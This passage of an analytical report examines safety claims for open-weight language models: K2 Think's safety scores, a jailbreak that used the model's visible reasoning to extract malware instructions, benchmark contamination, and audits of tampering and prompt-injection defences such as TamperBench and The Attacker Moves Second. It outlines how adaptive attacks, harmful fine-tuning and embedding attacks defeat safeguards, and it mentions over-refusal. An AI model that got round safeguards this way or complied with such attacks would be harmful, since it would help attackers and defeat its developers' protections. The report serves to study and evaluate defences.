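| Threat model | Not stated; the tests cover plain requests and harmless retraining | Prompts, altered internal signals, and harmless or harmful retraining of stated length |
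| Limits in the abstract | None | The model can use information supplied in the prompt |
| Limits elsewhere | A brief mention of over-refusal in the introduction | A section on limitations and a report of failed experiments |
| Tests by others | Refuses plain requests; fails under harmful retraining and several cheaper attacks | The results above are all the developers' own |

Someone who restored the model's missing biology knowledge in 2,000 training steps would refute the main claim of Deep Ignorance. SafeLM's claim to be "natively safe" is as hard to refute as "safe and aligned" on the model card for the invented model Heron. As the last row shows, other researchers have found more problems with SafeLM, but this comparison is limited because the tests described here did not cover Deep Ignorance as thoroughly.

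Deep Ignorance has a broad subtitle, *Filtering Pretraining Data Builds Tamper-Resistant Safeguards into Open-Weight LLMs*, which mentions neither biology nor a limit on the tampering. The models were weak for their size. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 72.4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model. O'Brien and colleagues state this limit in the paper, but readers who see only the title will miss it.

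The difference in wording isn't evidence of what either team wanted. Deep Ignorance deals with knowledge of one subject, which has a clear boundary and an existing benchmark, so a narrow claim was easy to write. SafeLM's developers wanted to reduce many kinds of harm at once, from harassment to fraud, and had no comparable boundary to put in a title. They could still have written on the model card that SafeLM keeps more of its refusals than an ordinary model after fine-tuning on school maths.

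## K2 Think, 2025 and 2026: one model described in a report, in the press and by its critics

K2 Think is a 32-billion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), one of the universities that developed Vicuna, released it with the technology company G42 on 9 September 2025. Its model card gives a safety score of 0.75, and its developers published all 23 test results used to calculate that score, whereas SafeLM's model card called the model safe without giving any test results. Within days of K2 Think's release, a security researcher had jailbroken it and a group at ETH Zurich had disputed its maths scores.

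### A university, a company and a government

MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) built K2 Think by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model. In its launch press release, MBZUAI (2025) called K2 Think "a defining moment for AI in the UAE". The release quotes Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs the university's board, and Peng Xiao, who sits on that board and runs G42. Both men also belong to Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology, so the same few people speak for the university, the company and the government.

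G42 supplied computing power. In the technical report, *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) also thank G42 for its expertise in "evaluation methodology and safety protocols". A third interested party was Cerebras, an American chip company whose hardware was to run the public version at about 2,000 tokens a second. The launch version of the report compared that speed with named Nvidia chips, but a later version compares it with "a regular cloud provider" instead.

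VentureBeat, citing The New York Times, reported that the project used 2,000 specialised chips and was part of a national effort to make the UAE a major player in AI. By comparison, the typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had four GPUs. If K2 Think's developers exaggerated, academic rewards are therefore only one possible reason, along with national prestige and the interests of two companies.

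### How 23 tests became one score

Cheng and colleagues took 100 cases from each of 23 public safety tests and gave K2 Think a "safe score" between 0 and 1 on each, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. They sorted the tests into four categories, averaged the scores within each category, and then averaged the four results:

(0.83 + 0.89 + 0.56 + 0.72) / 4 = 0.75

They wrote that this score "establishes a solid safety profile". The individual results varied far more than the four averages:

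| Category | Tests | Average | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 7 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.49, requests involving physical danger |
| Staying safe in conversation | 3 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.73, a set of contested dialogues |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 3 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.35, attempts to extract hidden instructions |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 10 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.37, harmful instructions hidden inside another task |

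K2 Think scored 0.56 on HarmBench, meaning it gave an unsafe response to 44 of 100 harmful requests. It scored 0.47 on a test of whether it would help with cyberattacks. The requests were direct, with no jailbreak, and chat models with refusal training usually turn such requests down.

An average can hide weak results, as with TAR's average over 28 attacks. A model with perfect scores in three categories that failed every test in the fourth would also get 0.75. Nothing suggests that Cheng and colleagues chose their categories to raise the score, since a plain average of all 23 tests is also 0.75.

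With only 100 cases per test, chance matters too. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 100)

which is 0.097 when p is 0.56. The true HarmBench score could therefore be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.66. The margin shrinks to about 0.03 for a score of 0.97, so the report's high scores are more certain than its middling ones. If the errors on different tests are independent, they mostly cancel in the overall average, which has a margin of only about 0.02. The 0.75 is thus the most precise number in the safety results, but it is also the least useful to someone worried about a particular kind of misuse.

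Cheng and colleagues also gave no baseline for "solid". They compared K2 Think's maths scores with those of 11 other models, but gave no safety scores for those models, or for Qwen2.5 before they fine-tuned it. A reader can't tell whether 0.75 is better or worse than usual, or whether the fine-tuning made the model less safe. Cheng and colleagues describe training the model on worked reasoning and rewarding correct answers, but they describe no stage devoted to safety.

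Cheng and colleagues concluded that K2 Think is "especially robust to sustained adversarial dialogues", but this claim also deserves some caution because the three tests behind it are fixed datasets from 2019, 2022 and 2023. The human testers who broke circuit breakers could adapt their prompts after every answer. None of the 23 tests involves tampering, although anyone can download K2 Think and retrain it.

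### What the authors admitted

Cheng and colleagues printed every score, including the weak ones. They wrote that HarmBench and the physical-safety test "reveal a weakness", and acknowledged that the model had some tendency to help with cyberattacks. They concluded from the jailbreak tests that they needed to "thoroughly improve our publicly deployed reasoning system". Any such improvement would reach people who used the website, but not those who had already downloaded the weights.

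They were less careful in the introduction, where they wrote that their online service provides "robustness, safety, and efficiency under real-world constraints". The abstract doesn't mention safety, and its boldest claims are about maths, speed and size. This fits the pattern of Alpaca and Vicuna better than the theory that authors exaggerate safety.

Summaries of the results left out the details. IFM's *K2 Think* page on Hugging Face lists the four averages and the 0.75, but none of the 23 scores and none of the admissions. VentureBeat printed the same five numbers on launch day and called their publication "a move toward responsible transparency". Every number in the article was right, and the 0.56 for cybersecurity might have made an attentive reader pause, but readers could not have learned from the article that the model had failed more than half of the cyberattack cases.

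The university's press release has no safety results. The closest it comes to discussing safety is a promise of "accountable AI" from MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing. Officials may not have thought that a safety score would help promote the model.

### The jailbreak

Çıtak (2025) reports in *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* that Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI jailbroke the model within hours of its release. K2 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and the public service let users read it in full. Polyakov's first attempt failed, but the visible reasoning revealed why the model had refused. He adjusted his next attempts accordingly, and after several rounds the model gave him instructions for making malware.

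Polyakov's attack was adaptive and used what the model's own output revealed about the safeguard. The 23 tests could not have measured vulnerability to such an attack directly, since none of them let an attacker learn from a refusal. But K2 Think's lowest score, 0.35, was for protecting its hidden instructions, which hinted at the weakness because Polyakov's method also relied on the model revealing rules it was supposed to apply without disclosing.

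An attack success rate cannot be calculated from one person's success, and a security company gains publicity from a fast jailbreak. Still, the result is close to what one would expect from the developers' own figures. An average score of 0.72 on the jailbreak tests means 28% of attempts led to unsafe behaviour. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 81% of the time.

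Each refusal helped Polyakov with his next attempt, so his attempts were more likely to succeed than independent attempts would have been. His jailbreak therefore contradicts the introduction's phrase about robustness and safety, but not the table of results.

The remedies Çıtak lists are to remove safety rules from the visible reasoning, plant false rules to mislead attackers, and limit how often one user can send malicious requests. A company can do all of this on its own website. None of it would stop someone who downloads the model and runs it themselves, because they can read all the reasoning and try as often as they like.

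Visible reasoning is also useful because it lets users check how the model reached an answer and lets researchers study its mistakes. K2 Think's developers advertised this transparency but had not tested what it would reveal to an attacker.

### The critique from ETH Zurich

A few days after the launch, the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich published a critique, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). The lab also runs MathArena, which tests models on recent maths competitions and supplied one of the tests in the K2 Think report. The lab therefore knew the subject well and had its own interest in how people run such tests.

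The dispute was about maths, where K2 Think's developers had claimed to lead all open models. Their average score was the share of questions answered correctly across four tests. Three of the tests are competitions with 30 questions each, and the fourth, Omni-MATH-HARD, has 173 olympiad-level problems, so it accounts for 66% of the average.

The SRI Lab found 87 of those 173 problems in K2 Think's training data. This is the same general kind of contamination as at Soofi S, but on a larger scale, affecting a third of all the questions behind the headline score. We don't know how much it raised the score, because a model may solve a problem it has seen through ability alone, or fail it despite having seen it. K2 Think averaged 67.99, compared with 67.20 for the best open rival, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That gap is about two questions out of 263, so K2 Think would lose its lead if contamination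 accounted for three of its correct answers.

The rival models may have been trained on the same problems. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't run the same check on their models. K2 Think's developers had used public datasets, and that openness exposed them to criticism when the SRI Lab searched the data.

The lab also objected that K2 Think had more help than its rivals. In the tests, a second language model first wrote a plan for each problem. K2 Think then produced three answers, and another model compared them in pairs to choose the best. The other models gave one answer each, without a plan. Cheng and colleagues disclosed this procedure and measured its effect, so the figures in their report are enough to show what the comparison looks like without it:

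| Model | All 263 questions | Three competitions | Omni-MATH-HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think with a plan and the best of three answers | 68.0 | 81.9 | 60.7 |
| K2 Think alone | 63.6 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.2 | 85.4 | 57.8 |
| Nvidia's 32-billion-parameter Nemotron | 65.8 | 79.0 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 86.0 | 53.2 |

Without the extra help, K2 Think scores lower than all three rivals in the table, including a model of the same size. Even with that help, it trails gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1 on the three competitions. Its overall lead comes from the one test where the SRI Lab found contamination.

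Cheng and colleagues could answer that they had always described K2 Think as a "system", and that the plan and the three answers are part of it. That description fits the website, but anyone who downloads the weights gets only the model. IFM's Hugging Face page nevertheless lists the system's scores under the label "pass@1", which normally means one attempt per question. A user who runs the page's sample code, which loads the model alone, should expect about 78% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for American school students, rather than the 81% on the page.

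The last main objection was that the report compared K2 Think with outdated rivals. Alibaba, for example, had released stronger versions of its Qwen3 models in July 2025. Cheng and colleagues explained in a note that they had left out a newer version of DeepSeek R1 because it performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1, which they had included. That reason is sensible but doesn't cover the other models.

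### Errors that favoured the model

The report also misstates a competing model's score. According to the text, K2 Think's 63.97 on a coding benchmark is far better than the 42.20 of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model. In the table beside it, gpt-oss-20b scored 73.22, more than nine points above K2 Think, and the 42.20 belongs to a Qwen model. Cheng and colleagues seem to have copied numbers from the wrong places. They made this mistake in the launch version and did not correct it in the later one, although they revised the comparison with Nvidia's chips.

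This looks like carelessness, since nobody hoping to deceive experts would print a false number next to the table that disproves it. But as with Soofi S, the authors overlooked an error that favoured their own model.

MBZUAI's press release claimed more than the report did. It said K2 Think led all open-source models "across" all four maths tests, but in the report's table it leads them only on Omni-MATH-HARD and in the combined average. DeepSeek V3.1 did better on each of the three competitions. A press office could turn "first on average" into "first on every test" without noticing, and journalists can easily repeat the claim. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI releases K2 V2 open-source reasoning model* repeated it when the university released its next base model, months after the SRI Lab's critique.

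### The second version

Some of the wording in MBZUAI's later announcements seems to respond to the critique, though they don't mention it. When it launched K2 Think V2 on 27 January 2026, MBZUAI (2026) described the training data as "fully decontaminated from downstream benchmarks to ensure fair and trustworthy evaluation". The new model's Hugging Face page lists neither Omni-MATH-HARD nor the coding benchmark from the first report. The original model's page still gives the disputed score of 60.73, with no note about contamination.

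V2 has 70 billion parameters and uses MBZUAI's own base model instead of Alibaba's. In the accompanying blog post, MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), the team reports "near perfect scores on standard harmful datasets" and describes the model's robustness and safety as "exceptional". The same post gives these results:

| Category | Share of safe responses | Risk level | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
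| Content and public safety | 98.20% | Low | Violent, hateful or criminal content, and medical advice |
| Truthfulness and reliability | 97.98% | Low | False information and attempts to deceive |
| Societal alignment | 97.25% | Low | Unfair treatment of groups, and toxic language |
| Data and infrastructure | 83.00% | Critical | Private and personal information, and physical danger |

In the last category, about one response in six was unsafe, nearly eight times the average rate in the other three. MBZUAI marked the risk "Critical" but wrote in the text that the model performs "satisfactorily" in these areas, with room for improvement. It doesn't give the threshold for "Critical" in the post. The label and the text contrast sharply, but a team determined to hide the weakness would hardly have published that label.

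IFM's *K2 Think V2* page on Hugging Face repeats the table and describes "a robust safety baseline". It mentions that the model needs to handle personal information better, but not its problem with physical safety, which was also among the first version's worst results.

### A familiar label on different tests

IFM labels the four categories "Safety-4", the name it gave the first model's score of 0.75, but the categories are new. The first version had one for jailbreaks and one for cybersecurity, and the new table has neither. MBZUAI doesn't give an overall score this time, but the four figures average 94%. Readers who compare that with the earlier 75% will see a large improvement, some of which may come from the change of categories. Without jailbreaks and cybersecurity, the first version's average would have been 0.86 instead of 0.75.

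V2 is probably safer than its predecessor. Its new base model had its own instruction training, and its near-perfect scores on plain harmful requests are a clear improvement on the first version, which scored 0.56 on HarmBench. The team also tested V2 against attempts to manipulate it, and the post links to a fuller set of results. But most people will see only the four rows, and none of them covers jailbreaks, even though the first version's most public failure was a jailbreak.

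The post does give one cybersecurity result: V2 refused 89.5% of requests to write code that exploits a security flaw, which MBZUAI calls an improvement of "over 66%" on previous releases. The earlier figure would be about 23% if that means percentage points, or about 54% if it means a relative gain. The first report's closest result, 47% for cyberattack assistance, matches neither, so the comparison probably uses another test. Even at 89.5%, someone who sends ten such requests can expect about one to succeed.

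MBZUAI also announced that V2 had fixed the first version's "over-refusal", meaning that it refused harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues had barely mentioned this problem in 2025, only listing "refusal calibration" among the things to improve. The fix was therefore announced much more clearly than the problem had been described, and the post gives no over-refusal figure for either version.

The people who tested V2 were not independent. They used Libra-Eval, a set of tools from the group whose paper *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a ranking of models by both safety and capability. The paper's two lead authors, Haonan Li and Xudong Han, worked at MBZUAI and at LibrAI, which maintains the tools, and are also among the developers of K2 Think and V2. They are well qualified to run such tests, and the first report's low scores show that their involvement doesn't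 guarantee a flattering result. But they helped build the model, the tools that test it and a leaderboard on which good scores raise a model's rank.

MBZUAI had the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluate V2's general abilities, but it names no outside tester for safety. Artificial Analysis found that the model's hallucination rate, roughly how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, had fallen from 89% for the base model to 52%. That is good progress, but the model scored 97.98% for "truthfulness and reliability" in the safety table. Both figures can be right, because the safety category covers misinformation and deception, and a model can refuse to write propaganda while still getting many facts wrong. Still, someone who saw only the safety table would probably expect a more reliable model.

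The project's plainest safety statement is about the base model for K2 Think V2. The Hugging Face page *K2 V2* lists "Not optimized for safety, moderation, or refusal behavior" among the model's limitations. Such a warning is easy to give about a base model, because nobody expects one to refuse anything. The page for K2 Think V2 has no list of limitations, only terms of use that mention possible errors and bias and make the user responsible for any harm.

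### How open is "fully open"?

MBZUAI made strong claims about the openness of both versions of K2 Think. Openness matters here because outsiders need the data to check the other claims. In 2025, MBZUAI called the first version "fully open source", beginning with its training data. The fine-tuning data was open, but the training data for the base model, which came from Alibaba, was not. MBZUAI conceded this in January 2026, when it announced that V2 was the first version to be open "from end-to-end".

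IFM released six more models, called K2 Horizon, on 3 September 2026, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story headlined *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), and the UAE newspaper The National published *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026). A day later, Cornelißen (2026) reported in the article *K2 Horizon*, on a German technology site, that the licence was in order but the promised training data was still missing.

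The data may have taken longer to prepare than the weights. But the SRI Lab found the 87 test problems within days because K2 Think's training data was already public. If the data arrives weeks after the model, outsiders can't look for such errors until much of the attention has passed.

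## Tests of many models and safeguards at once

Most of the audits so far covered one model or one kind of safeguard and used their own attacks and scores, so their results are hard to compare. Several larger studies have run the same tests on many models, including models from companies, which makes it possible to check whether academic safeguards fail more often than others.

### 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

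*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were unmodified releases from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, half base models and half chat models. The other five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a different published safeguard: circuit breakers, TAR, LAT, Triplet (an extension of circuit breakers) and ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing when someone suppresses its internal refusal signal.

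Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two use harmless text to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Three use openly harmful examples, which are in French in one of the attacks, and three teach the model to comply when a request contains a certain kind of wording. The ninth attack alters the model's input embeddings while it runs, as Schwinn and Geisler did to attack circuit breakers.

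A badly chosen attack setting, such as too few training steps, can make a weak safeguard look strong. The team therefore ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, for a total of 6,720 trials, using software that chose new settings based on earlier results. The team tried only one setting for the embedding attack because each run required seven to eight times as much compute.

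From each set of 40, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful model that had lost no more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Without this limit, the search can select models too damaged to be useful. In one case, the accuracy of the version with ReFAT fell from 40% to 0%, so it would comply with harmful requests but could hardly help anyone carry them out. The limit is rough because the team used only 140 questions, few enough that chance can move a score of 44% by about eight points in either direction.

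The measure of harm was StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own scoring method. A language model decides whether each answer is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other answer. A refusal scores 0, an answer rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625, and an answer rated 5 and 5 scores 1. Unlike HarmBench, StrongREJECT gives vague answers low scores, but it can still give a high score to a wrong answer that is specific and convincing.

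Under the most successful of the nine attacks, every one of the 21 models scored above 0.68, including the five with added safeguards.

### How the leading defence lost its place

An earlier version of the paper was more hopeful. Its abstract named Triplet as a leading defence, whereas the abstract of the version for the KDD conference in August 2026 says that current defences largely fail. The two versions report very different refusal rates after malicious tampering, averaged over the attacks:

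| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusals, earlier paper | Refusals, KDD paper |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 15% | 10% |
| Triplet | 38% | About 9–13% |
| TAR | 32% | 38% |

In the KDD paper, the models with circuit breakers, LAT and ReFAT also refused only about 9–13% of harmful requests. With four of the five safeguards, therefore, the model refused about as rarely as it would have with none.

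The earlier attacks used few harmful examples. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning used 64, and the attacks based on special wording mixed 100 harmful examples with 4,900 harmless ones. Such mixtures simulate a customer's attempt to get past a company's checks on training data, but nobody checks what people do with weights they have downloaded. The later attacks used 1,350 examples, all harmful, ran for up to 1,024 steps, and varied the chat format.

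Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them defeated Triplet. The amount of data probably mattered. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no added safeguard, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best StrongREJECT score from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

Hossain and colleagues had at first judged safeguards by attacks that were too weak, a mistake that auditors also find in papers on defences. There were signs of this in the earlier results, where Triplet reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.77 to 0.52 but reduced the score under the worst attack by only 0.01.

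Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin, who co-wrote the earlier version, had also helped create Triplet. That gave them a reason to favour it, but the praise matched the team's results at the time, and the team then ran the stronger tests that contradicted that praise.

Triplet was designed to resist jailbreaks and embedding attacks, so its failure under fine-tuning doesn't refute the claim that it resists those. TAR is the only one of the five that simulates fine-tuning during training, and the only one that kept many of its refusals in the later tests. But it also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 16% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 44% for ordinary Llama 3. The required answer letter was missing from 22% of its answers, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%.

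The KDD paper also includes a weakened attack, which some safeguards partly resisted. These safeguards may still slow down an attacker with little data or skill.

### First on refusals, last on usefulness

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, ranked eleven models by a different measure, and TAR came last. They fine-tuned each model for 500 steps to restore dangerous biology knowledge. Every 100 steps they calculated

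score = (1 − accuracy on WMDP's biology questions) × accuracy on general questions

and then combined the results over the whole attack. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, which has no special protection against tampering, came first with 0.358. LAT scored 0.321, circuit breakers 0.297 and TAR 0.145. Meta's ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, so LAT was barely ahead of a company model without an added safeguard.

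The first part of this formula treats every wrong answer as safe. A model that knew no biology and guessed among four options would score about 0.75 on this part. TAR scored 0.917, so it got only about 8% of the questions right and was probably failing to give valid answers. Its general accuracy of 14.4% also suggests this.

A paper could accurately report that TAR did best of the five safeguards on refusals after tampering, or that it did worst of eleven models on a measure that included usefulness.

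### Thousands of examples, hundreds of steps

Papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues found that outside tests showed resistance to only several hundred training steps, even for safeguards designed to resist tampering.

Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier version of that paper and give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. Their own attacks also look larger or smaller depending on the unit. A paper could truthfully give the size of one attack as 1,024 steps, 16,384 examples (16 per step), or 1,350 examples (each used about 12 times).

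The gap is probably still real. Qi and colleagues had broken TAR with attacks from its developers' own tests, so a difference in units can't explain that failure. Casper and colleagues also doubt that more steps would provide much protection, since thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 well-known defences through the model's input, without changing any weights. Some of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, but most target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text, such as an email, that a model is processing for another person.

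Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got these rates:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Remind the model of its real task | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt harmful answers as they form | 100% |
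| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The other two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, failed in every case the team tested. The team used roughly the original test for each defence, so the rates can't be used to tell which one is strongest. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the study did not measure how much each attack needed, so a defence that failed here might still delay an ordinary attacker.

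Nasr and colleagues blame the way researchers test their defences. Many reuse a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence. Limited computing power is part of the reason. The string-searching attack, for example, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find one short string. Repeating this for hundreds of requests is a lot of computation for a group with four GPUs.

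More than 500 people also attacked defences by hand in an online contest for the study. Between them, they succeeded on every task in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. A university group can't easily recruit 500 attackers, but its members can spend some time trying to break their own defence, as Nasr and colleagues recommend.

The study also states, without giving figures, that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. If such rates impress reviewers, conferences may favour weak defences.

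The company defences did no better than the academic ones. Google makes Model Armor, Meta makes PromptGuard, and Protect AI is a security company. PIGuard, the academic detector, resisted attack the longest of the four. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, so they were reporting a weakness in their own company's product.

### Large developers and small ones

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions, first in plain words and then with 11 kinds of jailbreak. Twenty-two models (37.3%) complied with more than half of the plain requests. Thirty-six models (61.0%) complied with more than 40% of requests on average across all 12 tests.

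The study lists results for each model, so a rough comparison between universities and companies is possible:

| Developers | Models | Plain requests that succeeded | Average over all 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek | 24 | 19% | 38% |
| Smaller companies, such as H2O.ai and Stability AI | 19 | 57% | 52% |
| Universities: TinyLlama, MobiLlama and PhoneLM | 11 | 59% | 44% |
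| MiniCPM, from Tsinghua University and a company | 5 | 25% | 44% |

On plain requests, models from universities and smaller companies did about equally badly, and much worse than those from the large developers. This suggests that a developer's resources matter more than whether it is a university. The university figure may not be representative, because seven of the 11 university models are versions of TinyLlama, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

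The university models' average is lower than their rate on plain requests partly because some of them didn't understand the jailbreaks. MobiLlama, from MBZUAI, complied with more than half of the plain requests, but an attack that starts with harmless conversation and gradually becomes harmful worked on it less than 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to limited ability rather than safety.

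Training methods also affected safety. In most of the pairs that Wang and colleagues compared, the model with an additional stage of direct preference optimisation was easier to break. One MiniCPM model complied with 18.6% of plain requests after instruction training, and a version with the additional stage complied with 45.7%. Hugging Face had used direct preference optimisation to raise Zephyr's MT-Bench score.

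### Cisco's test of eight company models

Larger company models also fail often when the attacker can hold a conversation. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models from companies including Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Google. On average, single-message attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time, and attacks over several turns succeeded 64.21% of the time. The multi-turn rates ranged from 25.86% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% for Mistral's Large 2.

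Human testers had earlier succeeded on 51.7% of requests against the released circuit-breaker checkpoint and 70.4% against Cygnet. The methods differ too much to rank the systems, but the academic safeguards and the company models failed at broadly similar rates.

Chang and her co-authors work at Cisco, which sells protection for AI systems, and their report recommends buying such protection. They used a language model to judge which attacks had succeeded, and they warn that it may have counted some failed attacks as successes and missed some successful ones.

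They attribute the differences between models to the developers' priorities, and cite Google's description of "rigorous safety protocols" to explain Gemma's low rate. But Gemma was by far the smallest of the eight models, so it may have failed to follow the longer attacks, as MobiLlama did.

Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate, so they are not a neutral comparison group. But their models and defences break about as often as academic ones under strong attacks, so academic incentives aren't needed to explain why safeguards are fragile. A simpler explanation is that nobody yet knows how to build a durable safeguard.

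Incentives could still affect the wording. According to Chang and colleagues, Mistral states that Large 2 has no moderation mechanisms, and Meta leaves other developers to adapt the safety of its models. Companies can promote a model for its abilities and say little about safety. Researchers who publish a new safeguard have to claim that it works, because that claim is the main reason for the paper.

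### Which safeguards get tested

These studies can't show what share of all safeguards would fail, because none of them tested a random sample. Nasr and colleagues picked well-known defences that covered a range of techniques. Hossain and colleagues used safeguards whose developers had released the weights. The studies also test some of the same safeguards. Circuit breakers appear in *The Attacker Moves Second*, *TamperBench* and *TamperTest*, so those three results are evidence about only one safeguard.

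Choosing prominent safeguards to test could bias the results in either direction. A safeguard may be well known because it works better than its rivals, or because its first results were unusually lucky, in which case later tests will tend to give worse results.

Auditors also gain from striking results. In a press release about TamperBench, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the University of Waterloo describes the 21 models as among "the most popular" and says that people can strip out their protections "with alarming ease". But eight were base models, which usually have little safety training to remove, and five were research versions with added safeguards. In the same release, Saad Hossain says more cautiously that current defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a public model will stay safe.

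An auditor who fails to break a safeguard has a less exciting paper to write, and readers may suspect that the attack was too weak. In a hypothetical example, auditors attack 40 safeguards and break 20. If they publish 18 of the successes and two of the failures, 90% of the published tests will show a broken safeguard, although the true rate is 50%. There seems to be no record of abandoned audits, so the size of this bias is unknown.

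Large tests such as TamperBench reduce the problem, because the researchers report every pairing of model and attack, whatever the result. But some favourable results still get little prominence. Hossain and colleagues report in an appendix, as a check on their own code, that after a fine-tuning attack Llama 2 7B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.03 with a defence called Booster, compared with 0.18 without it. In the same appendix, they report a result that could have been a paper of its own, which is that they found no benefit from another defence, RSN-Tune, even when they ran its developers' original code.

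## Peer review and citation of safety claims

Besides audits, researchers have two ordinary ways to correct a false safety claim. Reviewers can question it before a conference accepts the paper, and authors who later cite the paper can say that the claim failed. Neither worked well for Sabre, a safeguard for image classifiers that a leading security conference accepted in 2024. Its authors tested it in much the same way as people test safeguards for language models, and the argument that followed is unusually well documented.

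### Sabre and the missing slope

Diallo and Patras (2024) designed *Sabre* to protect image classifiers from pictures that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model mislabels them. Sabre filters each picture by frequency, meaning how fine its details are, and then reconstructs it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published the paper.

The usual measure for such a defence is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the model still labels correctly under attack. To find a damaging change, the attacker repeats a step like this one for every pixel:

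new value = old value + small step × sign(slope)

The slope, or gradient, is the rate at which the model's error grows as the pixel gets brighter. The attacker brightens the pixel if the slope is positive and darkens it if the slope is negative. If a fault in the code makes every slope zero, the attack never changes the picture, the model keeps labelling it correctly, and the tester concludes that the defence works. Researchers call this gradient masking. The problem was familiar by 2024, because Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had published a well-known paper in 2018 on the false sense of security it produces.

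Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found clear signs of gradient masking in Sabre's evaluation and traced them to a bug in the test code. After he corrected one line in Sabre's repository, the defense's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras responded by modifying Sabre and adding a component that their paper had not described. The new version also had a bug. Carlini changed one more line, and robust accuracy dropped below the baseline. After he posted his paper on 6 May 2024, Diallo and Patras changed the defence again. Carlini disabled one line of it while computing his attack, which again reduced robust accuracy to 0%, and added the result to a second version of his paper on 27 May.

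By then, Diallo and Patras were defending a version of their safeguard that the symposium's reviewers had never seen. After an audit, TAR's developers had instead left their safeguard against retraining mostly unchanged and weakened their claim about it. Improving a broken safeguard is also a good response, but the new version needs its own tests, and the original paper's acceptance is not evidence that it works.

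The two sides also disagreed about what "adaptive attack" means, which matters for judging Carlini's last attack. An attacker may disable part of a defence on a private copy to work out how to change a picture, then submit that picture to the complete defence. If the attack succeeds, it has beaten the complete defence, not a weaker version. Most people who study such attacks would call this adaptive, because the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to get around it. It also fits the threat model. According to a summary of Diallo's talk at the symposium, Diallo and Patras were concerned with attackers who may have complete knowledge of the model, and an attacker with that much knowledge can delete a line from a copy.

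Reviewers could hardly have found the bug without reading or running the code, which few of them have time to do, but its symptoms are easier to spot. A standard check for gradient masking is to let the attacker change a picture so much that it could become plain grey. No model can do better than guess at that point, so if the defence still scores well, something is wrong with the attack. A reviewer can ask for that test without reading the code.

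### What NeurIPS tells reviewers to check

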